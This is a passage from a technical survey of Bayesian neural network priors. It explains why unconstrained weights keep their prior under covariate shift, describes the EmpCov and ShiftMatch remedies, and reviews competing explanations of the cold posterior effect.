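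Wenzel and colleagues conclude that, from a subjective Bayesian view, $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$ is a poor prior for this network. The experiment shows that the prior is a bad statement of belief about images, but it doesn't measure how much harm the prior does after training on 50,000 of them. Researchers disagree on the separate question of whether the prior explains the cold posterior effect, in which sharpened posteriors predict better than the Bayesian one.

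Widening the prior, the usual way to make it less informative, only makes the predictions of a ReLU network without biases more confident. Narrowing it far enough gives every class a probability of 10% for every image, with almost no variation between draws, which is also a strong assumption. No value of $\sigma$ makes the prior uninformative about the function. A prior that is vague about the weights can still strongly constrain the functions, and the architecture determines which of their properties it constrains.

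## Weights that the data do not constrain

Training data can correct a badly chosen prior only where the likelihood depends on the weights. Suppose the weights split into two parts, $u$ and $v$, such that the likelihood depends only on $v$ and the prior treats the two parts as independent. Bayes' rule then gives

$$p(u, v \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D} \mid v)\,p(v)\,p(u)}{p(\mathcal{D})} = p(v \mid \mathcal{D})\,p(u).$$

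The posterior for $u$ is the same as its prior, however much data there is. If the modeller picked a prior standard deviation of 1 for convenience, the posterior standard deviation is also 1. This is harmless if $u$ never affects a prediction, but it matters if $u$ has no effect on the network's outputs for the training inputs and does affect them for inputs it meets later. Such inputs often appear under covariate shift, a change in the distribution of inputs between training and use.

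### A pixel that is always black

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) starts with the simple case of MNIST, where the handwritten digits sit in the middle of a 28 × 28 image and many pixels near the border are zero in every training image. In a fully connected network, pixel $k$ affects unit $j$ of the first hidden layer only through the product $x_k w_{kj}$, where $x_k$ is the pixel's value and $w_{kj}$ is the weight connecting it to the unit.

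If pixel $k$ is zero in every training image, this product is zero for any value of $w_{kj}$, so neither the training outputs nor the likelihood depends on $w_{kj}$. The isotropic Gaussian prior makes $w_{kj}$ independent of all other weights, so we can put $u = w_{kj}$ in the formula above, and the posterior of this weight equals its prior. This result is called the dead-pixel lemma.

When the data do not constrain a weight $w_{kj}$, it appears in the log-posterior only in the term $\log p(w_{kj})$. The MAP solution therefore puts the weight at the peak of its prior, which is zero for the default Gaussian.

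The difference has no effect on clean digits, but it matters when the border is noisy. Suppose 100 pixels are dead, the prior has a standard deviation of 0.1 (the width Izmailov and colleagues used on MNIST), and the test images have Gaussian noise with standard deviation 3 (one of their tests). If the dead pixels' weights are drawn from the prior, these pixels add a random shift with standard deviation $\sqrt{100} \times 0.1 \times 3 = 3$ to each hidden unit's input, whereas they add nothing if the weights are zero.

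Averaging over the posterior cancels these shifts in a linear model, so the mean prediction equals the MAP prediction and only the uncertainty grows. The shifts don't cancel in a neural network, because each shifted value passes through nonlinear layers. Izmailov and colleagues prove that in a ReLU network with bounded weights, a bright enough dead pixel makes the predicted class of nearly every sampled network independent of the rest of the image, so the class depends on weights that the data did not constrain.

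### Dependent inputs and image patches

The lemma extends to any linear relation among the inputs. Suppose that every training image satisfies $\sum_i c_i x_i = c_0$, with the constants scaled so that $c_0^2 + \sum_i c_i^2 = 1$. Then for each first-layer unit $j$, with bias $b_j$, the combination

$$\sum_i c_i w_{ij} - c_0 b_j$$

keeps its prior distribution $\mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$, and the MAP solution sets it to zero.

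The proof rotates the inputs to turn the relation into a dead pixel. If we treat the bias as a weight on an extra input that always equals 1, every extended training input is perpendicular to the vector $(c_1, \dots, c_m, -c_0)$. Rotating the coordinate axes so that the first one points along this vector makes the first rotated input zero in every training image. An isotropic Gaussian is unchanged by rotation, so the rotated weights are still independent and the lemma applies to them.

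For example, if two neighbouring pixels have equal values in every training image, the data constrain only the sum of their weights, $w_1 + w_2$, and the difference keeps its prior. If the two pixels differ by $\delta$ in a test image, the input to the hidden unit shifts by $\delta(w_1 - w_2)/2$, a random amount with standard deviation $\delta\sigma/\sqrt{2}$. The result also applies to border pixels that are constant but not zero, as they are after the usual rescaling of the inputs.

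Very small training sets always leave such relations. Fifty MNIST images span at most 50 of the 785 directions of the extended input, so at least 735 combinations of each unit's weights keep their prior. Izmailov and colleagues compared MAP with HMC sampling on small samples of MNIST, and tested both on ordinary digits:

| Training images | MAP | HMC |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 66.4% | 53.4% |
| 100 | 74.3% | 65.4% |
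| 1,000 | 90.2% | 90.3% |

They think the gap closes because the directions with little variation are much the same in 1,000 images as in the test images.

The relation need not hold exactly. In Bayesian linear regression with $n$ examples and noise variance $\sigma_n^2$, the posterior variance of a weight along a principal direction in which the inputs have variance $s^2$ is

$$\Big(\frac{1}{\sigma^2} + \frac{n s^2}{\sigma_n^2}\Big)^{-1}.$$

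With $\sigma = \sigma_n = 1$, 50,000 examples and $s^2 = 10^{-6}$, the posterior variance is 0.95, hardly less than the prior's.

In a convolutional layer, each weight is applied to many pixels, so a dead pixel in the corner usually does no harm. But the layer is equivalent to a fully connected layer applied to every small patch of the image. If a linear relation holds in every training patch, the data therefore leave the prior on some combination of filter weights unchanged. This also suggests that corruptions should do more harm when they create new kinds of patch. Moving a digit sideways only rearranges the patches, and Izmailov and colleagues found convolutional Bayesian networks very robust to it. Gaussian noise creates patches unlike any in the training set, and the same networks performed badly on it.

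### Bayesian networks on corrupted images

The practical problem appeared when Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran HMC on a ResNet-20 with 40,960 CIFAR-10 images and a Gaussian prior of variance 1/5. Each sample took about an hour on 512 of Google's TPU chips, and the 720 samples needed as much computation as 60 million passes of ordinary training. They then tested the network on CIFAR-10-C, a set of CIFAR-10 test images with 16 kinds of corruption at five intensities.

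On clean images, the Bayesian model average beat the MAP solution by more than 5 points, but on the most strongly pixelated images it scored 44% and the MAP solution 69%. Pixelation is an extreme case. Averaged over all corruptions and intensities, near-exact inference with HMC scored 70.9%, about the same as a single trained network (71.0%) and well below an ensemble of 50 networks (77.0%).

The first group of Izmailov and colleagues ran smaller experiments to find the cause. The table gives accuracies for a network with two hidden layers of 256 units, trained on MNIST:

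| Test images | MAP | Mean-field variational inference | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Rescaling | 77.6% | 70.5% | 69.5% |
| Edge outlines only | 68.0% | 70.0% | 63.3% |
| Stripe | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |

They then tested the mechanism using the principal components of the training images, which are perpendicular directions in input space, ordered by how much the images vary along them. Along the components with little variance, the first-layer weights sampled by HMC followed the prior almost exactly, while the MAP weights were close to zero. They also added Gaussian noise to the test images along only the 50 components with the least variance. The MAP solution was very robust to this noise, but the Bayesian average was not. When the noise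 was along the 50 components with the most variance, the two did about equally well. This is stronger evidence than the corruption scores, because the Bayesian network did worse than the MAP solution only when the noise was in the directions where the theory predicts a difference.

Izmailov and colleagues argue that uncertainty does not excuse the Bayesian network's poor accuracy on corrupted images, because the images are still easy to recognise. They also measured log-likelihood and calibration (how closely confidence matches accuracy) for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The Bayesian network beat the MAP solution on average but was far behind deep ensembles on heavily corrupted images. For the strongest pixelation and impulse noise (random black and white pixels), it was worse than the MAP solution on both measures.

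### Why MAP and deep ensembles escape

Weight decay sets the unconstrained weights to zero, so changing the input along the directions those weights act on does not change the output of a trained network or of a deep ensemble of such networks.

Part of the robustness of ordinary training comes from its small initial weights. Without weight decay, a weight attached to a dead pixel has a gradient of zero and stays at its initial value, which is small in standard recipes. Izmailov and colleagues found that networks trained without weight decay remained competitive on corrupted MNIST, and that starting from larger weights made them worse on most corruptions. Ordinary training therefore has a built-in assumption that an input that never varied in training should have almost no influence. For noise and blur, this assumption is much better than the Gaussian prior's.

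Mean-field variational inference partly avoids this problem. A linear relation usually involves many weights, and an approximation that treats the weights as independent cannot be wide along one combination of them and narrow along all the others, so it ends up too narrow along the unconstrained combination. For a single dead pixel, the unconstrained direction is one weight, so the approximation can match the prior there and has the same problem as HMC.

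### The EmpCov prior

If unconstrained weights keep their prior, one remedy is to give them a better one. Izmailov and colleagues propose EmpCov, short for empirical covariance, for the weights that enter each first-layer unit:

$$w \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\ \alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I), \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^n x_i x_i^\top.$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the centred training inputs, $\alpha$ sets the overall scale, and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number that keeps the prior proper. Along a principal component with variance $s_i^2$, the weights have prior variance $\alpha s_i^2 + \epsilon$. Along a direction in which the training inputs never vary, the prior variance is only $\epsilon$, so posterior samples stay near zero there, as the MAP solution does. For a convolutional layer, $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the image patches. The later layers keep the isotropic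 Gaussian.

EmpCov consistently improved on the isotropic Gaussian for a fully connected network on MNIST and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and made both networks competitive with deep ensembles. The gains were largest on noisy images and on new data sets, such as photographs of house numbers for a network trained on handwritten digits. EmpCov raised the accuracy of a convolutional network on MNIST from 32.7% to 58.3% under Gaussian noise, and from 90.7% to 96.5% under impulse noise.

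The same network hardly improved on brightened or foggy images, because these corruptions shift the average pixel value. Adding a constant to every pixel changes every output of a filter by that constant times the sum of the filter's weights. Brightening moves the average pixel by 1.44 standard deviations. For a 5 × 5 filter with independent weights of standard deviation 0.1, the sum has standard deviation 0.5, so brightening typically shifts all the filter's outputs by about 0.7. Izmailov and colleagues added a second prior that pulls each filter's sum towards zero. With this prior, the Bayesian network matched or beat MAP on all but two of the standard MNIST corruptions, but the prior did not help with strong Gaussian noise.

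EmpCov also assumes that directions with more variance matter more, which can be false. Izmailov and colleagues trained networks on digits with ten added pixels that indicated the class, and tested them without those pixels. The fully connected network scored 90.8% with the isotropic Gaussian and 87.0% with EmpCov, because the misleading pixels lay along the components with the most variance and EmpCov allowed them larger weights. They describe a similar problem with digits written on varied wallpapers, where the wallpaper could account for most of the variance.

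Changing the shape of the prior without using the inputs did not solve the problem. Laplace, Student-t and other heavy-tailed priors all did poorly under Gaussian noise, brightness and fog. A cold posterior at temperature 0.01, which makes the distribution of an unconstrained Gaussian weight ten times narrower, helped with some kinds of noise but gave little improvement on average.

### Is a prior built from the inputs still a prior?

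A prior is supposed to be fixed before the data arrive, but EmpCov uses the training inputs. Izmailov and colleagues defend it by pointing out that it doesn't use the labels. A classifier models the labels given the inputs, so using the inputs to set the prior does not count any label twice. MacKay's method of setting the prior's width by marginal likelihood does use the labels.

Bayes' rule normally gives the same posterior whether the data arrive together or in two batches. This fails if a modeller recomputes $\Sigma$ when the second batch arrives, because the prior then changes after the first labels have been observed. Computing $\Sigma$ once and keeping it fixed avoids the problem.

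Wang and Aitchison (2022), in *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks*, show that the dependence on the inputs can move out of the prior altogether. Leaving out $\alpha$ and $\epsilon$, draw $u$ from an isotropic Gaussian and set $w = \Sigma^{1/2}u$, which gives $w$ the covariance $\Sigma$. Then

$$w \cdot x = u \cdot (\Sigma^{1/2} x).$$

EmpCov gives exactly the same predictions as the isotropic prior on a network that first multiplies each input by $\Sigma^{1/2}$. Modellers already rescale inputs with statistics from the training set, and nobody calls that a violation of Bayesian principles, so it is hard to object to EmpCov only because its prior depends on the training inputs.

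A better question is whether the belief behind EmpCov suits the task, and someone who has never trained a network could form a view on that. Wang and Aitchison contrast EmpCov with Zellner's g-prior from 1986, which uses the inverse matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ and so favors larger weights where the inputs vary less. An input direction with 1% of the variance of another contributes 1% as much to the variance of a hidden unit's input under the isotropic prior, 0.01% as much under EmpCov, and equally much under Zellner's. Wang and Aitchison suspect that Zellner's prior suits informative features with very different scales, and that EmpCov suits images, where low-variance directions are probably uninformative.

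EmpCov covers only the first layer, but the same problem can occur deeper in the network. If a hidden unit outputs zero for every training image, the posterior over its outgoing weights, given the weights in earlier layers, is the same as the prior, and a corrupted image may make the unit's output nonzero. Wang and Aitchison's method, ShiftMatch, acts on every layer. It transforms the hidden values of test images so that their means and spatial covariances match those of the training images. Because it doesn't change the prior or the training, they could reuse the weight samples from the big HMC experiment. At the highest intensity of CIFAR-10-C, ShiftMatch raised the accuracy of the HMC samples by 24.6 points and that of a deep ensemble by 12.4 points, after which the two performed about equally. Applying the transformation only to the input worked much less well, which suggests that the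 deeper layers matter too. ShiftMatch needs a batch of similarly corrupted test images, which EmpCov and the plain methods don't use, so its lead over them comes partly from the extra data.

### Redundant directions in large networks

Besides dead pixels, which are visible in the data, overparametrised networks have many free directions that correspond to nothing visible in the inputs. Kobialka and colleagues describe them with the Jacobian $J$, which contains the derivative of each network output on the training set (rows) with respect to each weight (columns). If a direction $v$ in weight space satisfies $Jv = 0$, a small step along $v$ changes no training output. These directions form the null space of $J$. The simplest example is the direction that changes only a weight attached to a dead pixel, because that weight's column of $J$ is zero.

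Kobialka and colleagues use a Laplace approximation around a well-fitting weight setting. Its precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance, is

$$H = J^\top \Upsilon J + \frac{1}{\sigma^2} I,$$

where $\Upsilon$ depends on the likelihood (for regression it is the identity matrix divided by the noise variance). For $v$ in the null space, the first term vanishes and $Hv = v/\sigma^2$. The posterior variance along $v$ is therefore $\sigma^2$, the same as the prior's.

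These directions can make it look as though the data do not constrain individual weights at all. In a regression network with 20,000 weights and 1,000 training examples, $J$ has 1,000 rows, so its null space has at least 19,000 dimensions. Even if the data fixed every other direction exactly, the posterior variance of a weight would average at least 95% of its prior variance.

The correlations between weights contain what the network has learned. Suppose the data determine the sum of 100 weights exactly and nothing else. Each weight then keeps 99% of its prior variance, and each pair has a correlation of about −0.01. A histogram of any one weight would look like the prior, and the 4,950 tiny correlations would hold all the information. Drawing each weight independently from its own histogram would lose that information, because the sum would vary almost as much as it did before any data.

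Kobialka and colleagues checked this pattern with far more sampling than earlier work had used. They drew 10 million samples from 10,000 independent chains for a network with four hidden layers of 16 units, trained on airfoil noise measurements. The weight distributions in the middle layers were close to the Gaussian prior, while those in the first and last layers often had several peaks or were much more concentrated, partly because of the biases. A much smaller network with one hidden layer had sharply structured weight distributions on the same data. Larger networks still had substantial correlations between weights. The data had clearly influenced the networks, since on the airfoil measurements ten sampling chains had half the test error of a deep ensemble that used the same computing time.

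They also looked for redundancy in networks with one hidden layer. For each posterior sample, they grouped hidden units with similar outputs on the training data and tested whether shifting weight between units in a group would change the network's output by no more than a constant. They found such shifts at nearly every sample, and more often in larger networks.

In their large HMC experiment, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues also found that most weights of the ResNet-20, and of a network that classifies film reviews, had posterior standard deviations close to the prior's, and only a few had much larger ones. The chains agreed well on predictions but not on all of the weights, so these standard deviations are less certain than the predictions.

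The theory is less general than the experiments. The Laplace argument assumes that the network is nearly linear in its weights around the chosen point, but the posterior spreads as widely as the prior along the free directions. The outputs may well change over that distance, even if a small step does not change them. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Kobialka and colleagues also derive how redundant units divide one unit's contribution to the output. That result describes the neighbourhood of the smallest weights that fit the data, and they assume that the posterior puts substantial mass there. This assumption is open to doubt because most of a high-dimensional Gaussian's mass lies in a shell far from the point of highest density.

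The null space depends on the training inputs. Moving the weights along a direction that leaves every training output unchanged can still change the output for a new image, which is how the dead pixels caused trouble. Kobialka and colleagues tested their networks on data like the training data, so their results do not show whether the prior-like weights of large networks are harmless under covariate shift.

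## Cold posteriors and the case against the Gaussian prior

The harm described so far appears on corrupted images, but in 2020 Wenzel and colleagues reported a problem on ordinary test data. They sharpened the posterior by raising it to the power $1/T$, with a temperature $T$ below 1, and found that networks sampled from this "cold" posterior predicted better than networks sampled from the Bayes posterior. This improvement, known as the cold posterior effect, became the main experimental argument against the isotropic Gaussian prior.

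### From a cold posterior to a bad prior

The argument has four steps:

1. If the prior and the likelihood are right and the inference is accurate, the posterior at $T = 1$ gives the best predictions on average.
2. Colder posteriors gave better predictions.
3. So the prior, the likelihood or the inference is wrong.
4. The inference passed its checks, and the likelihood is the one that works well in ordinary training, so the prior is the main suspect.

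The first step is a theorem. Suppose that nature draws the weights from the prior and then draws the labels from the likelihood. Given the training data, a new label $y^*$ then follows exactly the Bayesian model average $p(y^* \mid x^*, \mathcal{D})$. Any other forecast $q$ has an average log-probability that is no higher:

$$\sum_{y^*} p(y^* \mid x^*, \mathcal{D}) \log q(y^*) \;\le\; \sum_{y^*} p(y^* \mid x^*, \mathcal{D}) \log p(y^* \mid x^*, \mathcal{D}).$$

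A cold posterior can therefore win on one data set by luck, but not on average over data sets drawn from the model.

The condition in the first step is hard to meet, because no one believes that real image classifiers are drawn from $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$. *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues, 2022) repeats Wilson and Izmailov's argument that every realistic model is misspecified somewhere, so it would be surprising if $T = 1$ were exactly optimal. That would easily explain a best temperature of 0.9, but a best temperature of 0.01 needs a more specific explanation.

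### Cooling also narrows the prior

A cold posterior changes the likelihood and the prior together:

$$p_T(w \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)^{1/T}\, p(w)^{1/T}.$$

Raising the likelihood to the power $1/T$ has the same effect as copying the training set $1/T$ times. For the isotropic Gaussian prior,

$$p(w)^{1/T} \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{\lVert w \rVert^2}{2T\sigma^2}\Big),$$

which is again a Gaussian, with variance $T\sigma^2$. At $T = 0.01$, a modeller who started with $\sigma = 1$ and 50,000 images is using a prior with standard deviation 0.1 and counting each image 100 times. For a network of 270,000 weights, the shell that holds the prior's mass shrinks from a radius of 520 to 52.

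Some methods sharpen only the likelihood instead of the whole posterior. With a Gaussian prior, the two procedures differ only in the prior's width, so trying many widths gives the same set of posteriors either way. Cooling does not move the MAP solution, because raising a density to a power does not move its peak. As $T$ approaches zero, the posterior concentrates on its highest points, and averaging over it becomes much like using a deep ensemble.

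So a benefit from cooling could in principle mean only that the prior was too wide. Wenzel and colleagues tested this directly.

### The experiments of 2020

Wenzel and colleagues used a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and a smaller CNN-LSTM that classifies IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, both with the prior $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$. They sampled with a stochastic-gradient method in which the temperature sets only how much random noise each step adds. Without the noise and two refinements that they added for accuracy, the method is ordinary gradient descent with momentum.

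On CIFAR-10, they ran the sampler for 1,500 passes through the data and averaged 27 networks. Accuracy and log-likelihood both improved markedly once $T$ fell below 0.1, and they stayed better down to $T = 0.0001$. At $T = 1$, the average did worse than a single network from ordinary training, which reached 92.2% accuracy. On the film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Lowering $T$ also improved calibration on both tasks.

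Wenzel and colleagues found that other researchers had been cooling their posteriors for years. Two earlier papers had done so unintentionally, one using $T = 1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ training examples because of a programming mistake and the other using $T = 1/\sqrt{50000} \approx 0.004$. The group knew of no published Bayesian deep network that performed well at $T = 1$.

They then tried to rule out the sampler as the cause:

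- **Known statistics.** In an accurate simulation, the sampler's momentum variables follow a known distribution whatever the network. Their samplers matched it.
- **A case with a known answer.** They generated data from small networks drawn from the prior, so that $T = 1$ had to be best. Their sampler and HMC both found $T = 1$ best.
- **Gradient noise.** They varied the batch size on CIFAR-10 from 32 to 256 images. Cooling helped at every size.
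- **Too few samples.** They extrapolated the test loss to an infinite number of samples. The gain was too small to rescue $T = 1$.

The second check used networks with at most three layers of ten units, so it provides little evidence about how well the sampler works on a ResNet-20.

In the first of three experiments on the prior, Wenzel and colleagues changed its variance, and the best temperature stayed far below 1 for every value they tried. With a variance of 0.001, performance was poor at all temperatures. Narrowing the prior did not give the same benefit as cooling, so that benefit must come mostly from the sharper likelihood.

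The second varied the amount of training data, because the prior has more influence when there are few examples. On the film reviews, the Bayesian predictions at $T = 1$ deteriorated quickly as the training set shrank, as one would expect from a bad prior. On CIFAR-10, however, they held up well, while the MAP solution got much worse.

The third experiment varied the size of fully connected networks on CIFAR-10. The best temperature was lower for deeper and wider networks. This is also consistent with a bad prior, because small errors in the prior add up over more weights, but a larger network may be more sensitive to a faulty likelihood too.

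Wenzel and colleagues concluded that the experiments implicated the prior, though it might not be the only cause. Their other main evidence was the prior predictive of the untrained ResNet-20, which gave nearly every image the same few classes.

### HMC without data augmentation

The most computationally intensive reply was the large HMC study by Izmailov and colleagues. Unlike the earlier ResNet-20, theirs used no data augmentation, the standard practice of randomly shifting and flipping the training images. They also replaced batch normalisation, which makes the output for one image depend on the other images in its batch, with a method that treats each image separately. Both changes give the network a well-defined likelihood. They used a smooth activation function instead of the ReLU to make sampling easier.

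The prior also determined how much computation sampling took. For a Gaussian of standard deviation $\sigma$, HMC produces an exactly independent new sample by simulating a path of length $\pi\sigma/2$. Izmailov and colleagues used this length because they expected the prior to set the scale of the posterior in a large network. With their prior variance of 1/5 and a step size of 0.00001, each sample takes 70,248 steps, and every step uses the whole training set.

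Posterior samples at $T = 1$ beat the alternatives:

| Method | CIFAR-10 test accuracy |
|---|---|
| One network, ordinary training | 83.4% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% |
| Stochastic-gradient sampling | 89.3% |
| HMC | 89.6% |

HMC also had the best log-likelihood. On the film reviews, they sampled the posterior at several temperatures, and $T = 1$ gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood. Colder posteriors were slightly better only on calibration.

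To find out why their results differed, Izmailov and colleagues ran Wenzel and colleagues' original code without data augmentation, and the cold posterior effect on CIFAR-10 vanished. Batch normalisation made little difference. Since this test kept the original sampler and Gaussian prior, it is strong evidence that neither is enough to cause the effect on the full CIFAR-10 training set.

Data augmentation is too useful to give up, though. Wenzel and colleagues trained a single network with it that scored 92.2%, while Izmailov and colleagues reached 89.6% using HMC without it. The two networks differ in other ways, and Izmailov and colleagues used fewer images, but a practitioner who wants the best accuracy will augment the data and see the cold posterior effect again.

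The film review results are harder to explain. Wenzel and colleagues, who sampled with stochastic gradients under a prior variance of 1, found the effect without any augmentation, but Izmailov and colleagues, who used HMC with a prior variance of 1/40, did not. Either difference could be responsible, and if it was the variance, the prior was part of the problem.

### Why the width and shape of the prior mattered so little

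Izmailov and colleagues also varied the prior's variance at $T = 1$, running one chain of 40 samples for each value. A very small variance hurt performance by regularising too strongly. The results hardly changed over a wide range of larger variances, and every variance they tried beat ordinary training.

They then compared three prior families on the film reviews, using 80 samples from one chain for each. The Gaussian and the logistic prior, which has somewhat heavier tails, both had variance 1/40. The third was a mixture of two zero-mean Gaussians with variances 1/40 and 1/160.

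| Prior | Accuracy | Calibration error | Log-likelihood per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.866 | 0.029 | −0.311 |
| Mixture of two Gaussians | 0.863 | 0.025 | −0.317 |
| Logistic | 0.869 | 0.024 | −0.304 |

The logistic prior was slightly better than the others, by at most 0.6 percentage points. All three priors are symmetric about zero and treat every weight as independent, so the comparison covers a small part of the possible priors. Izmailov and colleagues interpret the results as showing that the architecture matters much more than the distribution of the weights, and that there is no strong evidence against Gaussian priors.

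They attribute the insensitivity to width to saturation of the class probabilities. A wide prior expresses a belief that the true classifier is very confident. The network is flexible enough to fit the training labels anyway, so the data do not contradict this belief, and the posterior consists mostly of very confident networks. Past a certain point, widening the prior has no visible effect because the probabilities are already close to 0 or 1. For example, if a two-class network prefers one class by a margin of 10 before the softmax, its probability for that class is 0.99995, and doubling all the outputs changes it by less than 0.0001.

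Averaging the predictions of overconfident networks can produce a prediction that isn't overconfident. If ten sampled networks are each almost certain, and seven choose "cat" while three choose "dog", the average probability of "cat" is about 70%. Izmailov and colleagues found some support for this in CIFAR-10 test images where the chain's predicted probability for the true class moved between values near 1 and near 0. They offer it only as a possible explanation.

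### Carefully chosen labels

Aitchison (2020), in *A Statistical Theory of Cold Posteriors in Deep Neural Networks*, attributed the cold posterior effect to the likelihood. The makers of CIFAR-10 told their labellers that wrongly including an image was worse than leaving one out, and one of the makers checked every label, so ambiguous images never reached the data set.

In Aitchison's model, $S$ people label each image independently, and the image enters the data set only if they all agree. If a network gives label $y$ the probability $p(y \mid x, w)$, the probability that all $S$ people choose $y$ is

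$$p(y \mid x, w)^S.$$

This is a likelihood cooled to $T = 1/S$, and it follows from ordinary Bayes' rule. Suppose one network assigns the correct class 99% probability and another assigns it 90%. A single label favours the first network by a factor of 1.1, while seven agreeing labels favour it by a factor of 1.95. Treating a unanimous label as one person's opinion ignores evidence, and cooling recovers some of it.

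Aitchison tested the theory on real data in three ways:

- **Galaxy photographs.** About 50 volunteers had classified each galaxy. On the galaxies that the volunteers agreed about most, cooling changed the test error and the log-likelihood by a factor of about 3. On randomly chosen galaxies, it changed them by only about 20%.
- **Fifty labels per image.** Another group had collected about 50 labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Training on those images with one label each gave a large cold posterior effect, and training with all the labels nearly removed it.
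- **Noisy labels.** Replacing some CIFAR-10 labels with random ones weakened the effect and eventually reversed it.

Aitchison concedes that the second result is unsurprising in one sense, because 50 labels make the likelihood 50 times stronger, much as cooling does. The third result is more informative. Aitchison argues that if a bad prior caused the cold posterior effect, label noise should make little difference to it. But this argument is not conclusive, because noisy labels also make a simple, less confident fit appropriate, which could hide a fault in the prior.

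The strongest evidence against the curation theory is that the cold posterior effect on CIFAR-10 disappears without data augmentation. The labels are equally curated either way, so the theory predicts that the effect should remain.

### Three ways to produce the effect

In *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021) tested whether each suspected cause could produce the effect alone. They used the original sampler and a ResNet-20 with unit-variance Gaussian priors. Without augmentation, $T = 1$ was close to optimal on the full CIFAR-10 training set and on SVHN, a set of about 73,000 photographed house numbers. They then changed one factor at a time from this baseline.

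Adding augmentation produced the effect on both data sets.

To imitate curation, they trained a network on part of the data, used it to simulate a pool of labellers for the rest, and kept only the images on which the labellers agreed. Curating only the training images produced no cold posterior effect, but curating the test images as well did. This makes sense because a sharpened posterior gives confident predictions, which score well when the ambiguous test images have been removed.

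To test the role of the prior, Noci and colleagues trained on random subsets of SVHN with 4,096 to 32,768 images, without augmentation and with the same number of gradient steps each time. The cold posterior effect appeared and grew stronger as the subsets got smaller. Aitchison's theory predicts no such change, because a random subset is as carefully labelled as the whole. They took the growth of the effect on small data sets as a strong sign that the prior is at fault.

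Other faults could produce the same pattern. *Priors Matter* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning, cites a proof that cooling stops affecting predictions with enough data and under several other conditions. If so, a cold posterior effect from any cause should shrink as the data set grows, and a small training set could also make a faulty likelihood more visible.

In a toy problem, Noci and colleagues drew points from two overlapping clusters, for which the best boundary is a straight line, and sampled the posterior of a network with one hidden layer. With 32 points, the posterior at $T = 0.01$ gave a simpler boundary than the one at $T = 1$. They suggest that the Gaussian prior may give too much weight to complicated functions and that cooling compensates. This seems to conflict with the experiments in which randomly drawn networks strongly favoured simple functions, but a prior can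 favour simple functions and still not favour them enough for a given task.

Noci and colleagues did not expect a single fix for the cold posterior effect, because data curation, data augmentation and the prior could each produce it separately. Exact inference would not always remove the effect either. They cite work by Adlam and colleagues on Gaussian process regression, where the posterior can be calculated exactly, but cooling still helps if the modeller overestimates the noise in the data.

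### Likelihoods that overstate label noise

Kapoor and colleagues developed the overestimated-noise explanation into a general account of classification. In regression, the modeller sets a noise variance, which specifies how reliable each measurement is. The softmax likelihood has no such setting, so a modeller who knows that every label is correct uses the same likelihood as one who suspects that a tenth of them are wrong.

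The softmax likelihood nevertheless implies a level of trust. Take one training image and $C$ classes, and suppose that before seeing the label every set of class probabilities is equally plausible. Observing a single label of class $y$ multiplies this flat distribution by $p_y$, which gives a Dirichlet distribution (the standard distribution over sets of probabilities) with an average of

$$\mathbb{E}[p_y] = \frac{2}{C+1}$$

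for the observed class. With 100 classes, this is about 2%, so the model would remain almost entirely unsure about a label it has just seen. With ten classes it is 18%. Cooling the likelihood raises the average to

$$\mathbb{E}[p_y] = \frac{1 + 1/T}{C + 1/T},$$

which at $T = 0.01$ is about 50% for 100 classes and 92% for ten. For clean labels, the cold model therefore states what people believe about the data more accurately than the model at $T = 1$.

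The calculation wrongly assumes that the network's class probabilities are uniform before training and that one image's label gives no information about another's. Kapoor and colleagues note that the actual prior over weights could make the posterior more or less confident than calculated. The ResNet-20 prior was very far from uniform.

They also explain why augmentation brings the effect out. At each step, the sampler sees one random version of each image. If there are $K$ possible versions $t_1(x), \dots, t_K(x)$, the gradients average out to those of the likelihood

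$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} \prod_{k=1}^{K} p\big(y_i \mid t_k(x_i), w\big)^{1/K},$$

in which each version counts as only a fraction $1/K$ of an observation. The augmentation that Wenzel and colleagues used, a possible flip and a shift of up to four pixels in each direction, gives $2 \times 9 \times 9 = 162$ versions. A network that treated them as unrelated images would have very little reason to fit any one of them.

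A temperature of 1/162 would count the augmented versions of an image correctly if they were independent evidence. They are not, because a photograph shifted by one pixel gives the network little new information. The right temperature for augmented data is therefore somewhere between 1/162 and 1, and nobody has a principled way to find it. Nabarro and colleagues tried the more orthodox approach of averaging the network's outputs over the versions of an image within the likelihood. Kapoor and colleagues report that the cold posterior effect remained in that model, even though it was absent without augmentation.

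Kapoor and colleagues replaced the softmax likelihood with one based on a Dirichlet distribution, with a parameter that sets how much label noise the modeller expects. With augmentation and $T = 1$, this likelihood matched or exceeded the performance of cold posteriors. They kept a plain Gaussian prior over the weights, which suggests that the prior had not limited those networks' performance.

### A confident prior in place of a cold posterior

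If the problem is that the model has too little confidence in the labels, a modeller might build that confidence into the prior instead of cooling the posterior. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (Marek, Paige and Izmailov, 2024) first tests whether a Gaussian prior can do this. It varies the prior's standard deviation for a ResNet-20 and measures the network's confidence on the CIFAR-10 training images before and after training.

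Before training, wider priors gave more confident predictions, as expected. After training at $T = 1$, confidence was low for every width. Cold posteriors could reach 99% confidence even when the prior's confidence was close to 10%. Widening the Gaussian prior therefore does not make the posterior at $T = 1$ assign high probability to the labels.

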